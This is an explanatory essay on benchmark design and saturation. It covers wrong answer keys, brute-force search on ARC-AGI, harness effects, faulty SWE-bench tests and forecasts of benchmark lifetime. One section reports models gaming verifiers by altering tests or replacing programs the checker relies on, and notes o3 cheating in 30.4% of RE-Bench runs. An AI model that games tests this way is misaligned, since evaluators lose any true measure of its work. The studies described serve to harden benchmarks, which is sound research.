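HLE's reviewers didn't have to check a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and independent experts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) puts the number of questions at 321 and reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and left about a fifth open to interpretation.

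Phan and colleagues then had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and let the original authors respond. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. For the whole public set, Phan and colleagues estimate 15.4%, based on a sample of 200 questions, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 10% and 20%.

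Some disagreements don't indicate an error in HLE. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up.

Even careful contributors could produce an error rate of this size. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the model check. If 2.9% of attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed, 15.4% of the questions sent to reviewers would have had wrong keys. This is only a rough comparison, because contributors could submit several versions of the same question and reviewers removed some of the errors.

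The organisers corrected the benchmark in several rounds. They invited the public to report errors, recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a model with web search could easily answer. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. One computer science question asks what share of a language model's draft text a second, identical model should accept. The official answer was less than 100%, because of rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the share is exactly 100%. A model that gave the correct answer would have been marked wrong, making the question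 more likely to pass the filter.

The revisions raised the scores of seven models by 8 to 12 points on the text-only questions, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the answer. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the text-only set.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The 689 uncertain questions may contain further errors. Human experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues also had several models attempt each question eight times and used the results as evidence, so the corrections may lean toward answers that models tend to give. They report that GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions after the revision and roughly 40% on the rest. The changed questions may have been fairly easy ones that passed the filter only because their answer keys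 were wrong, or the corrections may have been too generous to the models.

### The case for filtering

Despite these problems, model filtering has practical advantages. It works for any subject with short answers that can be marked automatically, and it requires no theory of what makes a question difficult. Running a question past a few models costs far less than an hour of a specialist's time. Filtering also removes questions that models can already answer from memory or guess from the wording.

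For designers, the main benefit of choosing questions that current models fail is that a new benchmark has room for improvement when it is released. Phan and colleagues built HLE because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older, widely used exam. At release, the best model they tested, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on HLE's text-only questions. About a year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, with 40.4% before the revisions and 48.2% after them. HLE could therefore still distinguish between models, even though a substantial share of its answers was probably wrong.

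The errors also had little effect on the ranking of the seven models, since the revisions only separated two that had been tied. Someone who only wanted to know which model was best could have used the original set. The errors matter more for measuring how far the models are from full marks, because a better model can't close the part of the gap that the errors cause.

A designer can keep most of these advantages and avoid the worst errors by having a specialist solve each question that survives the filter. Suppose that in the example with 906 questions, the specialist reproduces the answer key for 80% of the sound questions and 5% of the faulty ones. Keeping only the questions where the specialist's answer matches the key leaves 485 sound questions and 15 faulty ones, and the share of wrong answers falls from 33% to 3%. At an hour per question, this takes about 900 hours, compared with 75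 hours at five minutes each. The designer should also run the panel again and publish the new scores instead of the zeros from the filter, and compare models that weren't on the panel separately from those that were.

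## Cheap attacks that bypass the intended difficulty

A solver may get the right answer without the ability a question is meant to test, even when a specialist has confirmed that the question is sound and its answer key correct. The question is only as hard as the easiest attack on it. If the intended route takes 2^60 steps and a fault in the verifier lets a solver pass after 2^10, the designer gains nothing by raising the intended route to 2^80.

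Switching to harder tasks may even make a benchmark's scores less meaningful. Suppose a bypass works on one task in five, and a solver uses it only where it can't do the task properly. If the solver can do 60 of 100 tasks, it scores 68, and 8 of its passes (12%) are undeserved. If the designer switches to 100 harder tasks and the solver can do only 5 of them, it scores 24, and 19 of its passes (79%) are undeserved. Something similar happened in CryptanalysisBench, where most of the full-strength breaks relied on programming errors.

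### Brute-force search in ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the puzzle collection now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task is meant to be unique, so memorising other tasks should not help. Two people who tried the private test tasks solved 97% and 98% of them.

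A program can also use the example pairs to check its own guesses. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), the two best programs in the first competition, in 2020, each had a fixed list of hand-written grid operations and searched for a sequence that turned every example input into the correct output. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks. But Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that for 49% of the tasks, at least one entry found the answer, mostly by some form of brute-force search.

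*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) says basic search could technically have scored 49% in 2020. This slightly overstates the result, because no single program came close to that score. But 49% is a more accurate estimate than the winner's 20% of how many tasks had no margin against search, because a task's margin depends on the best solver for that task.

Scores rose slowly for several years. The best was still about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than ten-thousandfold since 2020. Later that year, the competition winner reached 53.5% with a model that adapted to each task during the test. In December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Chollet and colleagues estimate that these runs cost $200 and $20,000 per task, so gaining the last 12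 points raised the cost per task about a hundredfold.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark, accepts that exhaustive search could eventually solve the tasks with unlimited computing. Since the second version, it has therefore published a measure of efficiency with every score, starting with cost. The Decoder reported that a panel of people solved all the tasks in that version for about $17 per task, while o3 solved 4% at about $200 per task. A high cost helps readers recognise a score that depended on a lot of computing, though it doesn't prove that the solver used brute force.

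ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but has fewer tasks that simple search can solve. Many of its tasks combine several rules or have steps that depend on the result of the previous step. Others use symbols whose meaning the solver must work out from the examples. The extra rules and steps mean that search needs more compute. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10,000 sequences of two operations and 100 million sequences of four, so each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by 100, adding 6.6 bits to the search.

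The 2020 winner's program fell from 17.0% on the first version to 1.6% on the second. This is weak evidence that the new tasks resist search in particular, because the other solvers fell even further in proportion. The 2024 winner dropped from 56.0% to 2.5% and the public version of o3 from 53.0% to 3.0%, though Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as mostly noise. The new tasks were clearly harder for every kind of solver, but at least two people had solved each one. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% at $0.20 per task (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)).

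### Making search expensive in ARC-AGI-3

Developers can also get around the intended difficulty by having a model invent and solve puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, checking the solutions with a program and training on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones may closely resemble something in the training data even if none of them has leaked. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct names for ARC-AGI's colours during a test, although the prompt neither mentioned the benchmark nor explained which number stood for which colour. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped.

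The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. It deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

The benchmark's design makes blind search less effective. The foundation had programs play each game at random for up to a million steps, and aimed for levels that random play wins no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play wins one of them once in 355 attempts. The scoring also penalises wasted moves. A level's score is the square of the ratio of human baseline actions to the solver's actions. A solver that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level,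 instead of the 10% it would get without squaring.

Only actions in the game count towards this score. A solver that has worked out the rules can try thousands of moves in its own reasoning, or in a simulation it has written, without losing points. The formula therefore discourages search only inside the game, and search outside it shows up only in the reported cost.

Search was still the best method when the foundation held a preview competition in 2025. The winning program scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions changed the screen and exploring as many of them as it could. The runner-up, which also relied on search, scored 6.71%. At the full release, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on a different set of games.

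A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. If a designer builds her own knowledge of the games into it, the score partly reflects her intelligence. With one hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation therefore excludes harnesses made for the benchmark from its official leaderboard. It also excludes all scores on the public games, because anyone can get 100% on those by replaying recorded human moves.

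### Two scores for one model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still below 1% in May, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% (The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%.

OpenAI suspected that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness was holding back its model, Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

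OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the easier public games, so it does not show that Sol beats Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. Chollet nevertheless accepted part of the criticism, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark, but he considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer and the tester reports them.

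In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the semi-private games, the 55 it uses to test commercial models. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning and summarising long conversations. The table gives some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run.

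| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The most widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points, and it comes from how the model keeps track of what it has learned. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models under equal conditions. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made this comparison.

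The higher score is the one that matters for whether ARC-AGI-3 still has a margin, because anyone attempting the games could use the Provider Adapter. By that measure, the margin on the semi-private games disappeared in about half a year. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it wasn't succeeding by trying moves at random. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in actions to remain a dividing line between people and AI systems. However, the action count doesn't show whether a model has trained on many similar games, which the foundation suspects happened with the earlier versions.

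People were still much cheaper than the 99.9% run, which cost about $342 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC-AGI-3 may also still be hard for solvers with little computing power. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) distinguishes frontier models, which play the public games without a computing limit, from competition entries, which must play hidden games offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. The foundation has said it is exploring what its next generation of benchmarks should test.

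### Leaked problems and faulty tests

Prior exposure is harder to avoid when a benchmark consists of real work already done in public. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each describing a bug or a requested change. The solver edits the code, and the verifier runs tests that the project's developers wrote. The developers' original solution is usually on the internet, so it may be in a model's training data.

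OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a detail the description never mentioned. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If every correct solution to those problems failed, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the missing 16 points would look like difficulty. A model that has memorized the original repair can still pass because the repair includes the unmentioned detail, so faulty tests favor models that have seen the answers. The error rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI's selection of the 138 worked like model filtering.

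Other tests in the benchmark are too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests for code that the original tests didn't reach. They then had models produce plausible but wrong repairs that passed the existing tests, and wrote further tests to catch them. In one problem, a program has to pass on a password as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 submitted repairs passed although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

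The 30 best systems on the leaderboard had submitted 11,041 repairs that passed the original tests, but 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues rewrote tests that seemed to require incidental details of the original repair, but they relied on language models for many of these judgements, so some of the rejected repairs may be correct.

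A score on SWE-bench Verified can therefore contain errors in both directions, which needn't cancel out. A system that scores 75% may have gained 15 points from undeserved passes and lost 10 points on correct repairs. The designer can't tell from the score alone how much room for improvement remains.

SWE-bench Pro has harder problems, but its tests are no better. It contains 731 problems in four programming languages, from projects whose licences make them less likely to appear in training data. The repairs average 107 lines across four files, and the best system solved 45.9% of the problems. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 problems that at least one system had passed, and they could strengthen the tests about as often as in the easier benchmark. Some of the passes on SWE-bench Pro are therefore probably undeserved too.

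A designer can keep problems private to prevent solvers from seeing them in advance, but this doesn't fix a faulty test. Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with private test sets don't saturate more slowly than those with public ones.

### Attacking and repairing the verifier

A solver that can run programs may be able to interfere with the verifier. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. To see how common such openings are, they told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models couldn't read the verifier's code, but at least one of them succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Their methods included altering the tests and replacing programs whose output the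 verifier relied on.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, puts the share at 22%. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the first study counted 13 vulnerable tasks out of 89 and the second counted 47. Both report exactly 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks that appear in several collections. The models were told to cheat, so these figures measure how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often models cheat in ordinary testing.

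Both studies then used AI models to make the repairs. One model attacks the verifier, a second changes the verifier to block the attack, and a third attempts the task as intended to check that a proper solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. The attacker can read the verifier's code, which partly makes up for it being weaker than the models that will later take the test. On one task, models with the code twice found an attack that 49 attempts without the code had missed.

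Zhong and colleagues ran this process with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the result against stronger models. On KernelBench, where the solver writes fast programs for graphics processors, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The success rate of known attacks, collected from public reports, fell from 62% to 0%. These figures come from a single task, although all 100 tasks in that part of KernelBench use the same verifier. The repairs were less effective on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which each have their own tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17%, and the rate for known attacks fell only from 50% to 39%.

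Zeng and colleagues added a step before the repairs, moving the verifier to a separate environment and copying over only the files that the solver was supposed to produce. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model in the GPT-5.6 family, then made the repairs. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which stronger models succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, before and after both steps.

| Model | Attack without help | Attack using known methods | Attack after reading the verifier | Honest attempt |
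|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |

The weaker model's repairs therefore held fairly well against stronger attackers that couldn't read the verifier, and hardly affected honest attempts. Much of the improvement came from the separate environment, which by itself reduced Opus 5's unaided success rate from 69.9% to 30.1%. Repeatedly attacking and repairing the verifier also worked better than collecting up to 15 attacks and repairing it once. After the single repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in at least 72.5% of attempts when it could read the verifier.

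The remaining weaknesses were concentrated in a few tasks. If every attempt by Opus 5 had an independent 12.1% chance of success, three attempts per task would defeat about 32% of them. It actually defeated 17.6%, so a designer could remove much of the risk by dropping the tasks it defeated.

The repairs are much weaker against attackers that can read the verifier. Many benchmarks publish their verifiers so that anyone can run them, and a solver may have been trained on the code or be able to look it up.

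Both studies also needed tasks that a model could already solve. Zeng and colleagues included only tasks that Luna had solved without cheating, so they could test whether a repair still let a proper solution pass. The designer of a new benchmark that no current model can solve would have only her own reference solution for this check. Zhong and colleagues used only the reference solution on KernelBench, and their repairs accidentally blocked a legitimate way of loading code.

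### One bypass is enough

A solver needs only one open bypass, so the designer has to close them all. If a task has 20 possible bypasses and the designer has an independent 95% chance of finding and closing each, she closes all 20 only 36% of the time. The separate environment in the second study helped so much because it blocked a whole class of attacks at once, including ones nobody had listed.

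More capable solvers also find more of the remaining openings. Before the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 23%, 44% and 70% of their unaided attacks on the same tasks, and they ranked in the same order on honest attempts. A designer who tested a verifier only with Gemini would have missed many attacks that Opus 5 could find. After the repairs, the three models' unaided success rates were within about four percentage points of each other, but when they could see the verifier's code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 63% of attempts and Gemini in 40%.

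## How long a margin lasts against learned systems

Suppose a designer has checked her answer keys and closed every bypass she could find, so that a model can raise its score only by getting better at the task. She can estimate how long her benchmark will last by placing models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and measuring how fast the best models move up it.

### A common scale for models and benchmarks

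Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had taken only seven or eight of the tests, but enough models had taken the same ones to link them all. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))).

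A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is low when the questions vary widely in difficulty, because a slightly better model then solves only the few additional questions near its own level.

A program searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't automatically rank newer models higher. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. This puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Since 2023, the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

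Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so a gain of 0.55 units a year is about 13 index points a year. Epoch AI estimates the gain at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

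### From slope to lifetime

The S-shaped curve becomes a straight line if one replaces the score p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal α × (C − D). A score of 10% has log-odds of −2.197 and a score of 90% has +2.197, a distance of 4.39. Each point of capability adds α to the log-odds. If the best models gain g points a year, the time they take to get from 10% to 90% is

4.39 / (α × g) years.

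Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the slopes of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.21 per point for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they need 1.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI and 3.9 years on WeirdML. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Index points gained per year | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
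|---|---|---|
| 8 (before April 2024) | 2.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 14 (since September 2024) | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 28 (if the rate doubled again) | 0.7 years | 2.0 years |

On the original scale, WinoGrande's slope of 1 means it would last eight years, or between seven and ten at the ends of the confidence interval for the yearly gain. So benchmarks can differ by a factor of five in how long they last against the same models.

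If the best model scores 2% rather than 10% on a benchmark like ARC-AGI at release, the top score should take an estimated 2.1 years to reach 90%. Starting at 1% adds only three months. The estimate is least reliable for such low starting scores. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat, low part of the curve.

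The erosion rate has already changed once. According to Epoch AI, the yearly gain rose from about 8 points to about 15 after April 2024. A designer who released a benchmark like ARC-AGI that month and assumed the old rate would have overestimated its life by more than a year. Ho and colleagues found the same break, with the gain rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so a designer shouldn't revise her forecast because of a detected acceleration alone.

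The formula also uses the progress of the best general models, while a benchmark's margin depends on whichever solver does best on that benchmark. The leading model on the index in December 2024 was o1. The curve predicts a score of 36% for o1 on ARC-AGI, but a preview of o3 scored 75.7% that month. Developers also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising where a photograph was taken. A benchmark in a field that developers care about may therefore stop being hard sooner than the general rate implies.

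### Lifetimes in doublings

The other common scale is human working time. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve relating the success rate to the logarithm of the time people needed. The system's time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

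Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the lifetime of a margin is the number of doublings it contains multiplied by the time each doubling takes:

log2(task length / current horizon) × doubling time.

If a benchmark's tasks take a skilled person 64 hours and the best system has a horizon of 4 hours, the margin is 16-fold, or four doublings. How long the margin lasts depends heavily on the assumed doubling time.

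| Doubling time | Lifetime of a 16-fold margin |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 12 months |
| 4 months | 16 months |
| 131 days | 17 months |
| 196.5 days | 26 months |
| 207 days | 27 months |

At the end of this period, the best system should solve half of the tasks, so the benchmark still has some room left.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three of the doubling times: 196.5 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling time of 207 days is close to the seven months METR originally reported. The estimates starting in 2023 and 2024 better reflect recent progress but include fewer models, so one unusual release affects them more.

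The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 (interval 129 to 211). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the new version uses the same method with more tasks. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimated life of a 16-fold margin from 22 months to 17. METR also acknowledges that the latest models fail few of its tasks, which makes the most recent horizons the hardest to measure.

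For a benchmark released in late 2026, the best single estimate of the doubling time of solvers' time horizons is probably four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. The 89-day figure is probably somewhat too short, because METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported that a correction had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

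The capability index gives a similar figure. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At 14 points a year, a doubling takes 4.3 months and a 16-fold margin lasts 17 months. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into time horizon, and at their yearly gain it implies a doubling every 4.1 months. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because both conversions were calibrated on METR's horizons. A designer could reasonably assume a doubling time of three to seven months, which means a 16-fold margin would last between one year and a little over two.

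A cryptographer's 40-bit margin lasts 60 years if it erodes by one bit every 18 months. That is 45 times as long as the benchmark designer's 16 months, because the cryptographer's margin covers ten times as many doublings and each doubling takes four and a half times as long.

The benchmark designer can't close this gap by choosing longer tasks. A horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months would reach a task that fills a 40-year career after about 12 doublings, or about four years. Unlike lengthening a key, lengthening a task also takes a lot of work, because doubling its length roughly doubles the work of the person who has to attempt it to establish how long it takes.

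### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a useful test of these calculations because its designers tried hard to make it last. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems for Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. A model taking the test can run programs as it works, and it submits its answer as a short program whose output the verifier checks.

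When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The general trend would have predicted that Tier 4 would stay hard for longer. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a fitted curve for Tier 4 that puts a score of 50% at 161.6 index points and a score of 95% at 176, which implies a slope of about 0.20. The best model in July 2025, o3-pro, had 147.5 points, for which the curve gives 5%, close to its actual score. Fourteen months of progress at the usual rate would have added about 16 points and raised the score to roughly 60%. To reach 97.6%, models would have needed about 32 more points, or 2.3 years.

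The forecast was therefore too long by a factor of two. The curve is rough and was posted with the advice to take it "with a huge grain of salt". Developers may also have improved their models faster in mathematics than in general. OpenAI, which makes Astra, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Nobody has shown that this access raised Astra's score, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

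The problem set also changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes in the corrected version, which followed on 12 June. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. These changes affected 42% of the original 350 problems. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

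These corrections explain little of the early progress. In Tier 4, Epoch changed or removed 19 of 50 problems. Even if the best model of July 2025 had earned all its points on the other 31, it would have scored only 8% on those. The corrections matter much more for high scores. If a correct answer to each of the 19 had counted as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. Scores would have stalled there, and Tier 4 would have seemed to have plenty of margin left.

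Such errors had already affected scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026, Epoch found a fault in the program that marked one of the problems. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved that problem but received no credit.

### How wrong answers imitate a long life

A benchmark can seem to stay hard because wrong answer keys cap the score. Suppose 15% of the keys are wrong, about the share that Phan and colleagues estimated for Humanity's Last Exam, and no model matches a wrong key. A model that correctly answers 95% of the questions with correct keys then scores 81%, and one that answers 99% scores only 84%.

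The error also makes models look weaker than they are. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 81% instead of 95% lowers a model's estimated ability by about 7 index points, or half a year of progress. Because the highest possible score is 85%, models will never reach 90%, but a designer who uses such scores to forecast when they will reach it will still get a date.

The designer can tell a real margin from this kind of plateau by looking at the questions that the best models still fail. If several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key is worth rechecking. This takes much less work than reviewing the whole set, but it will miss errors in questions where the models disagree.

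### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks that ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years. Most had appeared in at least five evaluation reports from major developers. The researchers classed 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more on the study's index, which has a maximum of 1.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average saturation index was 0.51 in the youngest group and 0.60 in the oldest, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties, age and the number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Citations and other signs of popularity added little once age was included.

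The lifetime formula predicts a much steeper rise in saturation with age. The best models gained about 50 index points in five years. Going from 10% to 90% takes less than half that gain on ARC-AGI and slightly more than that gain on WeirdML. Yet 45.5% of the oldest benchmarks were not highly saturated.

Part of the explanation is probably that many leaderboards, as Akhtar and colleagues warn, are out of date and leave out new models. If developers stop testing on a benchmark, the five best scores on record may stay far apart indefinitely, even if every current model would get nearly full marks. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) found that developers tend to drop benchmarks on which their models already score highly.

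They also used a simpler measure, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had scored at least 80%. Of 52 benchmarks that these companies had used, 27 had reached this mark by about August 2025. Of the 25 that had not, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and only two from earlier years. This age pattern is much clearer than the one in the 60-benchmark study, and closer to what the formula predicts. But this measure will never count a benchmark as saturated if enough of its answer keys are wrong.

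The link between saturation and the number of questions is partly built into Akhtar and colleagues' index, because a larger test measures the same gap between models more precisely. A benchmark with more questions therefore counts as less saturated even if models score just as close to full marks on it. The added precision helps with ranking models, but it doesn't mean the questions are harder for them.

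The finding by Akhtar and colleagues that private test sets don't help prevent saturation is based on only four private benchmarks. If privacy cut the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a large effect. The comparison of answer formats is more informative because it covers 28 benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar formats and 31 that require free answers. The two groups were of similar age and showed no meaningful difference in saturation.

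Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. GPQA, which went through several rounds of expert review, fits this pattern. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues that it took two years to saturate, even though reasoning models appeared midway through that period and quickly saturated several mathematics benchmarks.

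### Spreading the difficulty and adding questions

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument with a limited range. A designer with a fixed number of questions can make them all about equally hard, which measures models precisely but only near that level of difficulty, or spread them over more levels, with fewer questions at each.

The size of this trade-off follows from the logistic curve. The table compares three designs, assuming that each question has a slope of 0.21 and that the best models gain 14 points a year. The last column gives the standard error of a model's estimated ability when it scores 50%, counting only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

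| Design | Time from 10% to 90% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, all at difficulty 150 | 1.5 years | 1.0 points |
| 20 questions each at 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 | 3.1 years | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 questions, all at difficulty 150 | 1.5 years | 0.3 points |

Spreading the questions doubles the lifetime. It also adds half a point of uncertainty, or about two weeks of progress, which the designer can remove by writing 2.6 times as many questions. The tradeoff seems worthwhile if she can write questions at 170 when the best models are at about 130. She can't test those questions on any existing model, so she may find out only years later whether they are as hard as she intended. Reviewers are also most likely to get these questions wrong.

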